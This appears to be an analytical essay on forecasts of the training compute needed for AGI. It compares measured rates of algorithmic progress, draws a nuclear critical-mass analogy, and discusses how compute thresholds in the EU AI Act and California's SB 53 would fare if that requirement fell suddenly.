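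*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* gives evidence that larger training runs still help, although some commentators had concluded that they no longer did. It uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models, released within eight months of each other, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute when the methods barely change. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its scores matched or exceeded what this estimate predicts. However, OpenAI could get more improvement for the same money through post-training.

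OpenAI did not apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that doing so would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare with competitors close behind. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking that forecast would require a reliable figure for the model's training compute.

GPT-5's smaller final run is also a poor measure of the total compute used to develop it, which includes many runs that the usual figure leaves out. Media reports put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

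### Three measurements of algorithmic progress

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image classifier AlexNet. The compute needed to match its 2012 performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with the compute requirement falling by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 a year, because researchers could not work directly on a task that no system could yet do.

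Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the AlexNet result was a weak basis. The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance level chosen. Early models can reach an easy level just by using more compute, so better algorithms appear to contribute little. They might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard level, so algorithms appear to contribute almost everything.

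The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. It replaces the model size N and the amount of data D in the Chinchilla formula with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more text. Fitting this formula to models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and others found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. With later data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times. The method assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false, and Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

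Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another method. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, four from each of three Llama families. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

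The weak point is k, which depends on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and progress by a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. Adding the statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1, which means no progress, and 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and say they lacked the data to test this.

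The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher measured how fast the training compute needed to reach a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average using weights Scher chose himself gives a fall of about 60-fold.

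The lines range from a twofold fall a year to a fall of about 30,000-fold. Grok 3 was the first model on the steepest line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. The field's algorithms hadn't improved that much in a week, so xAI, which developed Grok, had evidently used much more compute than it needed. When a critic raised this problem, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the finding of fast catch-up doesn't depend on those two models. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

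A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a high rate of progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model was a reasoning model that used many more tokens per answer and cost more to run on the tests, so part of the saving in training was shifted to use.

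The table shows what each rate would do to a training requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP in five years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Stated range | 10³⁰ FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, distilled ones excluded | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 200×, around a guess of 20× | 10²⁴ |
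| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | as above | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

### Why 60 times a year cannot run for five years

If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years, from 10³⁰ to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, based on published estimates of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A large company could plausibly afford that much compute.

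If the requirement falls by a factor of 60 each year, five years reduce it by a factor of 60⁵, or about 780 million, to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-2 in 2019. This figure is also nearly a thousand times less than the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimated for a human brain from birth to age 32.

A rate that leads there in five years must reflect something temporary, and much of it comes from copying. Once a capable model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its outputs (distillation) or have it write training data. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Copying can make the second AGI need much less compute than the first, but it can't reduce the compute needed for the first, because there is nothing yet to copy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be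 60× per Year* draws the same distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier.

The measurements also cover very short periods. The line for a score of 45 runs from February to September 2025, when companies were adding one new technique, reasoning, to all their models. A developer can add reasoning to a model only once. Gains in one skill also don't necessarily multiply with gains in another. If the compute needed to train for mathematics falls tenfold one year and the compute needed to train for programming falls tenfold the next, the compute needed for a model with both skills hasn't fallen a hundredfold.

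Even a rate of 3 may not continue if companies stop building larger models. In 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these estimates and described experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared an older kind of network, the LSTM, with a modern transformer. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the saving is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the switch to transformers and from Chinchilla's rebalancing, and both save more in larger runs. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that save more compute as training runs grow. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred thousand times below the scale of the extrapolation.

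The review suggests that better training data explains even more of the progress. Its guess for the total rate, including post-training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though it warns that this guess could easily change. A factor of 3 to 10 a year seems a reasonable working range for the frontier, but over five years the ends of that range differ by a factor of about 400.

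### Recent training runs beside the anchors

Cotra's assumptions about money and hardware have held up well. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. She assumed that $1 million bought 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of compute would halve twice by 2025. These assumptions imply a largest run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, very close to the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost only about $500 million, so she overestimated the spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy.

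The anchors assume 2020 methods, and a FLOP in 2025 achieved more, so comparing Grok 4 with them requires an adjustment. The table shows the comparison for five of the anchors, first without the adjustment and then assuming that methods became 3 or 6 times as efficient each year for five years.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | No adjustment | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 20 times too little | 12 times more than enough | 390 times more than enough |
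| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20,000 times too little | 80 times too little | 3 times too little |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million times too little | 25,000 times too little | 800 times too little |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million times too little | 250,000 times too little | 8,000 times too little |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 200 billion times too little | 800 million times too little | 30 million times too little |

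By either adjusted figure, companies have passed the median of the lifetime anchor without producing anything that raises world economic growth to 30% a year. This counts against that anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%. Companies are now close enough to the short-horizon anchor that the next few years should test it.

Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress also looks too low. For the short horizon, she thought better algorithms could cut the compute requirement about a hundredfold at most. If they cut it threefold each year, they would have reached that limit in a little over four years, by about the end of 2024.

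The abilities of recent systems are harder to place on this scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long the software tasks that a system completes half the time would take a human expert. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Alexander treats such results as evidence about which horizon is right, and argues that they rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds.

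That inference confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon H concerns feedback during training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Most of current models' training is next-token prediction, where feedback is almost immediate, yet they can now complete tasks that take a person hours. If anything, this suggests that a model can learn long tasks without a long training horizon, which favours the anchors that require less compute. Reinforcement learning uses longer tasks, which weakens this point somewhat.

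### What the retrospectives found

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mainly to algorithms improving faster than she had assumed. He cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which checked Cotra's assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's later version of her model against Epoch AI's data. "Effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of its use, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms had improved 3-fold a year rather than the expected 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. *Takeoff speeds update*, another check of Davidson's model, finds an even larger gap, with growth of about 12-fold against an expected 2.5-fold.

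GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply effective compute by about 2.35 a year (1.41 from spending, 1.32 from cheaper hardware and 1.26 from algorithms). At that rate, the gap closes in 2051, a year before her median of 2052. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, it closes in 2035, and with the full 10.7-fold growth a year, it closes in 2031. This calculation leaves out her ceilings and the faster rise in spending she expected before 2025, but Crox got a similar date, 2030, when he put the new figures into Davidson's full model.

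These calculations only change how soon someone reaches the requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which remains as uncertain as it was in 2020. Cotra allowed for human designs being less efficient than the brain by comparing pairs such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, argued that these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, it is unclear which year's algorithms the anchors describe and exactly how many years of progress to subtract from them. The adjusted columns in the table above have the same problem.

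Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's objection proved right. Alexander regards reasoning models as a visible bend in the trend but not the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that letting models compute for longer while answering was exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, and that it explains much of the speed-up. The size of the gain favours Alexander. A tenfold saving in training compute brings the forecast date forward by about one year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold annually, and by under three years at Cotra's rate. That can't account for a twenty-year difference, although later reasoning models may have saved more than the early ones. Yudkowsky was nonetheless right, without using a model, about the direction of the error.

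Cotra has also revised a different forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the best system at the end of the year would manage software tasks of about 24 hours. She withdrew this prediction in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after METR's result for Opus 4.6. The system had completed 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and she now expected the best system to manage tasks of over 100 hours by December. She noted that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure such systems.

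Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She counted research as fully automated if a company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. Her 2020 report had a different target, AI that raises world economic growth to 30%. A system could automate AI research years before it had that effect, or without ever having it. Alexander describes the 2020 report as a forecast of AGI. Some of the apparent fall in the requirement since 2022 comes from such changes of target, and measurements of algorithms or compute can't show how much.

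### Where the disagreement stands

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that AGI will come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, that needs much less compute. His best evidence is the brain itself. If Cotra's figure is right, a person reaches adulthood on about 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less than Grok 4 used, so some method of learning must be at least that efficient. The human genome is small, so whatever evolution contributed must be compact, even if it is very hard to find. This answers the usual objection that evolution had already done most of the learning before birth. Byrnes has a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but his argument about when anybody will find it is much weaker. The measured rates of algorithmic progress don't help predict when, because they describe improvements to the present kind of model.

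Others think the present approach is nearly sufficient for AGI. Alexander writes that companies seem on track to reach AGI before progress in computer chips breaks down, and Crox's recalculation gives a date of 2030. Their case depends on effective compute continuing to grow about tenfold a year. Spending cannot rise at its recent pace indefinitely, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow as spending growth does.

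Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any scale. He thinks they lack a model of the physical world to plan with, and that researchers need a different architecture to provide one. If he is right, no amount of compute would be enough for the present approach to reach AGI, and faster algorithmic progress would not bring AGI closer. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was more limited in his claim, telling Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that he had seen no sign that more compute without new ideas would make AI agents reliable enough for a job such as planning a wedding.

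Narayanan's claim is easier to test than LeCun's. He said he would change his mind if a small team built such an agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell. METR's figures don't settle this, because they record the length of task that a system completes half the time, and a customer would want it to succeed almost every time. Opus 4.6 succeeded in all six attempts on only four of METR's 19 longest tasks.

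## What the 1940 revision implies for AGI compute

The measured rates of algorithmic progress leave open whether someone will find a different way to build AGI that needs far less compute. The uranium case looks relevant here, because the expected size of a bomb fell from tons to about a pound once Frisch asked about a different material. An argument from that case to AGI needs four premises:

1. Any estimate of how hard something is to build assumes a route.
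2. A different route can be cheaper by orders of magnitude.
3. A single insight can reveal that route within weeks.
4. Nobody has shown that AGI has no such route.

If these premises hold, forecasters should put some probability on a sudden fall in the compute AGI needs. The premises are as consistent with 1% as with 40%, and most of the objections are about how large the probability should be.

### Who makes the argument

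The closest published version is Steven Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), he guesses that such an algorithm would need a thousandth of the training compute that companies used for language models in 2022. The largest runs of that year took roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess comes to about 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP. He thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough, even for training.

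Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where large profits are at stake. His examples of ideas that could have come years earlier are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, "arguably", nuclear chain reactions. The list is thin, and he relies much more on the brain as proof that a better algorithm exists.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that more data and computing power will not be enough for general-purpose AI, and that the conceptual breakthroughs it needs are "inherently unpredictable". He quotes John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take between five and 500 years. Unpredictable timing only weakly supports the third premise, because a breakthrough could come next month or take centuries.

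Writers who make this point often cite an example from nuclear physics. getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview with an AI researcher, recalls that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and that Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, a summary of Russell's book of that name, likewise concludes that sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable and that it isn't safe to assume general AI is far off.

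The story of Rutherford and Szilard is good evidence that a leading expert's dismissal can be worthless, but poor evidence about estimates of how much something will require. Rutherford had not estimated how much material a chain reaction would need, and Szilard didn't know of an element that would sustain one. Ord adds that Szilard may have had the idea a few days later, that historians dispute how clear it was to him, and that nine years passed before anyone built a working reactor.

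Ord also draws lessons for AI from the bomb's history. He finds that several very different routes to a bomb would have worked, and that many national programmes were held back because they knew only a few of them. He draws no conclusion about the compute AGI would need, and neither he, Byrnes nor Russell applies the 1940 calculation to training compute. The four-premise argument is therefore a reconstruction that combines Ord's point about routes, Byrnes's about algorithms and Russell's about timing.

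### An insight without a number

Critical mass is a physical constant with a known formula, and there is no comparable constant or formula for the compute AGI needs. A researcher who invented a better learning algorithm could not calculate how much compute it would need to reach AGI, and would have to train systems and see what they could do.

A sudden fall in the estimate is therefore less likely for AGI than it was for uranium. Forecasters have no shared calculation to which they could apply the new idea, and they would probably argue for years about what it implied. They already disagree about Byrnes's figure. One reader of his post replied that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a comparable model would need about 100 trillion bytes of memory, thousands of times what a consumer graphics card holds. This assumes one parameter per synapse, which may not hold for a different algorithm.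 Neither side in this dispute has a check comparable to the area of the nucleus, which physicists could use to reject a cross section of 10 barns.

The lack of a formula could also make the requirement itself fall more abruptly. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum gave officials five years' notice of the bomb. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to surpass people in nearly every field at most two years after it seems irrelevant to AGI. He doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run, in which case there would be no convincing evidence that AGI needed little compute until an AGI existed.

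The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect a memorandum like the one of 1940, with a much lower estimate of the compute AGI needs that experts soon take seriously. It doesn't show that a way to build AGI with much less compute is unlikely to exist.

### A smaller mass that still needed an industry

Even the smaller mass of 1940 took a huge industrial effort to produce. Ord distinguishes "insight", which lets a few talented people make sudden progress, from "grind", which takes money and many workers. By his figures, only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on science, and about two-thirds went on building the facilities. The insight of 1940 led governments to start the grind but did not remove the need for it.

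A large improvement on one measure can also leave another almost unchanged. Ord writes that plutonium releases about three million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but explosive power per dollar did not jump. Even without counting development costs, each additional plutonium bomb probably cost more than TNT with the same explosive power.

Training compute is likewise only one requirement for AGI. A route to AGI that needed much less compute for the final training run might still take years of experiments to find and refine. But FLOP are a better guide to cost than kilograms of uranium were, because an operation on a given chip costs about the same whichever algorithm uses it. If the number of operations in a training run falls by a factor of 10,000, its cost should fall by about as much.

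The main exception would be an algorithm that runs badly on existing chips. A reader of Byrnes's post asked whether a very different design would need new hardware. If it did, each operation might cost more at first, much as each kilogram of U-235 did.

The gas centrifuge is better evidence for the second premise than the critical mass, because it reduced the effort per kilogram. Ord reports that centrifuges separate isotopes about 50 times as efficiently as the methods used in the war. British, American and Soviet researchers had all run into practical trouble with centrifuges and turned to other methods. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made them work with fairly minor improvements based on existing engineering. The centrifuge was a neglected route that proved much more efficient, but the gain was less than two orders of magnitude and took years to achieve.

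Reactors show that a route can need less of one material but more of another. By Ord's figures, a reactor moderated with heavy water needed one or two tonnes of uranium, while one moderated with graphite needed about 50. But few plants made heavy water, and Germany's dependence on one in Norway left its programme open to Allied sabotage.

### Fusion and the memory of successes

People looking for examples of sudden technical progress are likely to think of the atomic bomb because it worked. Attempts that turned out harder than expected are less famous, so counting only famous cases makes downward revisions look more common than they are.

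Fusion power is a counterexample from the same branch of physics. In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory in California suggested in *Nature* that a laser pulse of about 1,000 joules might be enough for a fuel pellet to release as much fusion energy as the laser delivered. Livermore's National Ignition Facility first exceeded this break-even point in December 2022, with a pulse of about two million joules, roughly 2,000 times the 1972 estimate. The lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid to obtain about three million from fusion, so a power plant was still far off.

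The 1972 estimate was for a known route and came from established physics. It was too low mainly because the pellets compressed less evenly and absorbed the laser light less well than the early calculations assumed. A good theory of the main process therefore doesn't guarantee that later revisions will be small or downward.

Estimates of the compute AI needs have also risen. Moravec's figure for running a human-level system rose a hundredfold in about twenty years, and McCarthy had thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough.

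To judge how often a requirement suddenly falls, forecasters would need a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew how the attempts turned out, and Byrnes's examples were not chosen that way. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the bomb and suggests comparing it with other projects, such as radar and human genome sequencing. He also mentions semiconductors, which improved through many small steps by many groups.

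But the estimated requirement rises only if developers learn that the route they were counting on doesn't work or needs more than they thought, because a route known to work sets an upper bound. Fusion is one example, and LeCun thinks language models are another, although he expects a different design to succeed and doesn't claim that it would need more compute.

### Many teams and small steps

In early 1940 almost nobody was trying to calculate the critical mass of pure U-235, so one conversation could greatly change the estimate. But AI researchers constantly test new methods, and companies have a strong commercial reason to adopt any that save compute. If a far better approach existed, someone would probably have already found a weaker but still useful version of it. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI progress to be fairly smooth.

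A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it but don't greatly exceed it. He took this to mean that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the alternatives might share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach. If so, their results are poor evidence about very different designs.

The transformer shows how a large saving can arrive gradually. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing together cut the compute needed by about four orders of magnitude, but researchers saw the benefit only over several years, as training runs grew.

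The history of nuclear physics is evidence against relying too much on the number of teams. According to Ord, Fermi's group split uranium nuclei in 1934, and the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested fission that same year, but the world's physicists and chemists did not recognise it for four years. Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor should mix its uranium and moderator evenly, and wrongly concluded that it would need enriched uranium. They corrected this only in 1943, when they learned through espionage that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. German and British scientists each measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out as a moderator. The British learned of their mistake from the Americans, but the Germans never did.

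More teams therefore help only if some of them question the assumptions the others share. In AI, most of the money goes into one approach. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) thinks leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. He expects that if the models stopped improving, the companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would resume from where it left off.

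Alexander also estimates how soon a new paradigm might come. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given number of years will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, the chance that the present paradigm of age a lasts at least another t years is

a/(a + t)

If the last major advance was a years ago, the chance of going another t years without an equally important one falls to 75% when t is a third of a. The transformer was nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Deep learning in its modern form was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance within about five years.

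This rough forecasting method estimates the chance of an important new idea, whether or not it saves compute. Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue from where language models stop. If only some new paradigms reduce the compute needed by four orders of magnitude, the chance of such a reduction in the next three to five years must be below his 25%.

Cheaper computing could also bring in more teams. One reader of Byrnes's post estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many small groups could then test unusual algorithms at that scale. The reader thought that reasons like these alone should not raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Falling costs make a breakthrough more likely, but they also make it more likely that several groups will approach it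 in stages.

A sudden fall in the compute AGI needs therefore seems less likely than the uranium case suggests, but the presence of many teams doesn't make the chance negligible.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much such a possibility matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP, Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor, but is very unsure of the exponent. She treats it as normally distributed with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP.

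Suppose also that the largest available training run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the amount used for Grok 4. Its exponent is 26.7, which is below the mean by

(31 − 26.7)/3 = 1.43 standard deviations

A normally distributed quantity is at least that far below its mean about 7.6% of the time, so the forecaster gives about an 8% chance that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough.

Now she adds a 20% chance that developers find a route that is cheaper by four orders of magnitude. If they do, the mean exponent falls to 27 and the chance that the available compute is enough rises to 46%. The overall chance is

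0.8 × 7.6% + 0.2 × 46% = 15%

Finally, she adds a 20% chance that the expected route fails and that the one that works needs four orders of magnitude more compute, with a mean of 35. This leaves 60% for her original estimate. The chance that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough falls only to 14%, because it was only about 8% under her original estimate. The route that needs more compute can therefore lower it by less than 8 percentage points, while the route that needs less raises it by 38, to 46%.

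The table's second column uses a much larger run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project with the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

| Forecaster's belief about the requirement | Chance that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough | Chance that 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 31, standard deviation 3 | 8% | 31% |
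| 20% chance of a route four orders cheaper | 15% | 40% |
| 20% chance of four orders cheaper, 20% of four orders dearer | 14% | 35% |
| Mean 31, standard deviation 3.9 | 14% | 35% |

Adding equal chances of routes to AGI that need less compute and routes that need more would lower the probability that a run larger than 10³¹ FLOP succeeds. The added uncertainty therefore makes both very early and very late arrival of AGI more likely.

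The 20% figure is an assumption that neither the uranium case nor Byrnes's argument establishes. The size of the reduction also matters. The 1940 estimate of 600 grams was 4.1 orders of magnitude below the 7.5-ton sphere that Furry mentioned in 1939, but the true critical mass was only 2.2 orders below that sphere. If the more efficient route in the example reduces the compute needed by 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of four, the chance that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough rises only to 11%.

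### What a sound forecast already contains

A serious objection to adding a separate allowance for undiscovered routes is that it counts the same uncertainty twice if the forecaster's original distribution already covers them. The last row of the table shows that she would have reached the same 14% and 35% by using a standard deviation of 3.9 instead of 3, without separately considering routes that need less or more compute.

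Probabilities also shouldn't move in a predictable direction. In the second row, the 15% is a weighted average of the 46% she would believe if developers found the low-compute route and the 8% she would believe if she learned they never will. She can expect her estimate to change suddenly, but that is no reason to raise it above 15% now. It is inconsistent to keep saying that the estimate is sure to fall without lowering it.

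Whether the original distribution is wide enough depends on how the forecaster made it. In his 2022 post on biological anchors, Alexander replies on behalf of forecasters such as Cotra that their model already includes a term for algorithmic progress, but that term covers only a steady fall in the compute needed. Cotra's wide range of anchors covers more of this uncertainty, and the bottom of the range already includes something like Byrnes's efficient brain, though she gave it little weight.

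The reconstructed argument changes an overconfident forecaster's estimate much more. With a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of only 1, the chance that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough is about one in 100,000. Adding a 20% chance of a route that needs 10,000 times less compute raises it to about 8%, the same as the wider distribution gave at the start. Almost all of that 8% comes from the added route.

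The uranium case is therefore most useful for checking whether a forecast covers only one route. A forecast of the compute needed to train a known design to a known score can reasonably have a small standard deviation, but a forecast for AGI can't, because nobody knows which design will work.

### A different analogy: the pile going critical

Writers on AI also make a second comparison with nuclear physics, which is easy to confuse with the first. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes the comparison between an AI that improves itself and a pile of uranium. Adding uranium to the pile has little effect until it reaches the critical mass, and then the reaction grows far faster than people can respond. Similarly, an AI might improve slowly until it is good enough to improve itself, and then advance very quickly.

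The analogy depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements k times as large in total. If k is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − k) times the first one, which is twice as large when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or more, the total grows without limit. For uranium, physicists can calculate the equivalent of k from measured properties of the metal and the size of the pile. For AI, k would depend on how much harder each new improvement is to find, and it could fall as the easy ones run out.

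This comparison concerns how fast an AI improves after reaching some level, whereas the 1940 revision concerned how much uranium people believed a bomb needed. Fast improvement and a lower compute requirement could each happen without the other. For example, an AGI that needed little compute might still improve slowly. Byrnes expects very fast progress even without self-improvement, because he thinks the less compute-intensive algorithm he has in mind would need little further work.

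Grace distinguishes the behaviour of a single pile from the historical jump in the power of explosives. No explosive in 1940 was twice as effective as TNT, but the best in 1945 was 4,500 times as effective. An improvement that large would have taken around a thousand years at the historical rate. She attributes the jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength. Chemical explosives also use chain reactions, so the chain reaction does not explain the jump. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to this jump.

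Her distinction also applies to the critical mass estimates. The energy in a uranium nucleus was the same before and after the memorandum. The large gap between chemical and nuclear energy is no reason to expect a similar gap between two learning algorithms. A claim that AGI can be reached with less compute needs evidence about algorithms.

### Rules that depend on training compute

A sudden fall in AGI's compute requirement would matter for laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the capabilities that create "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than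 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its full set of duties applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold is a sensible substitute for capability only while capable models need a lot of compute. Ordinary algorithmic progress weakens this connection a little each year, and a sudden fall in the compute required could end it.

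In the worked example, the original forecast gives a 2% chance that developers could train AGI with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and a 5% chance with less than 10²⁶. Adding a 20% chance of a method that needs 10,000 times less compute raises these figures to 7% and 11%. If Byrnes is right, AGI would need 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than the EU threshold and 10,000 to 100,000 times less than California's.

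Both laws allow some revision. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

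These procedures suit gradual progress better than a fall in required compute that takes only weeks. An annual review can keep up with a requirement that falls threefold a year, but a capable model trained by a new method could be in use long before the next review. The Commission's power to designate a single model would be more useful then, but only if the Commission knew about the model, and a small company below the threshold might have no reason to report it.

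Setting a much lower threshold in advance would also have drawbacks. A limit of 10²² FLOP would cover a large number of ordinary models, including many from universities and small firms, and regulators would struggle to find the few that mattered. In California, lowering the compute threshold alone would not subject a small company to the fullest duties, because those also depend on a revenue test.

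Byrnes is pessimistic about regulation for this reason. If his low-compute algorithm became known, he expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superhuman AI from scratch. Governments would then gain little from knowing where all the large data centres were and what code they ran. He also thinks it very unlikely that governments could control researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. One of his readers added that limits on compute might push companies to look for more efficient algorithms. That effect is probably small, since companies already have a strong financial reason to use less compute.

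Revisable thresholds are still worth having because they impose little burden and handle well the gradual progress that researchers have measured. The possibility of a sudden fall in the compute needed is a reason to add triggers based on what a model can do, such as its results on tests of dangerous capabilities, and to require developers of any size to report any model that meets them. These tests can be run only once training has produced a model, so regulators would still need the compute threshold for advance notice of large runs.
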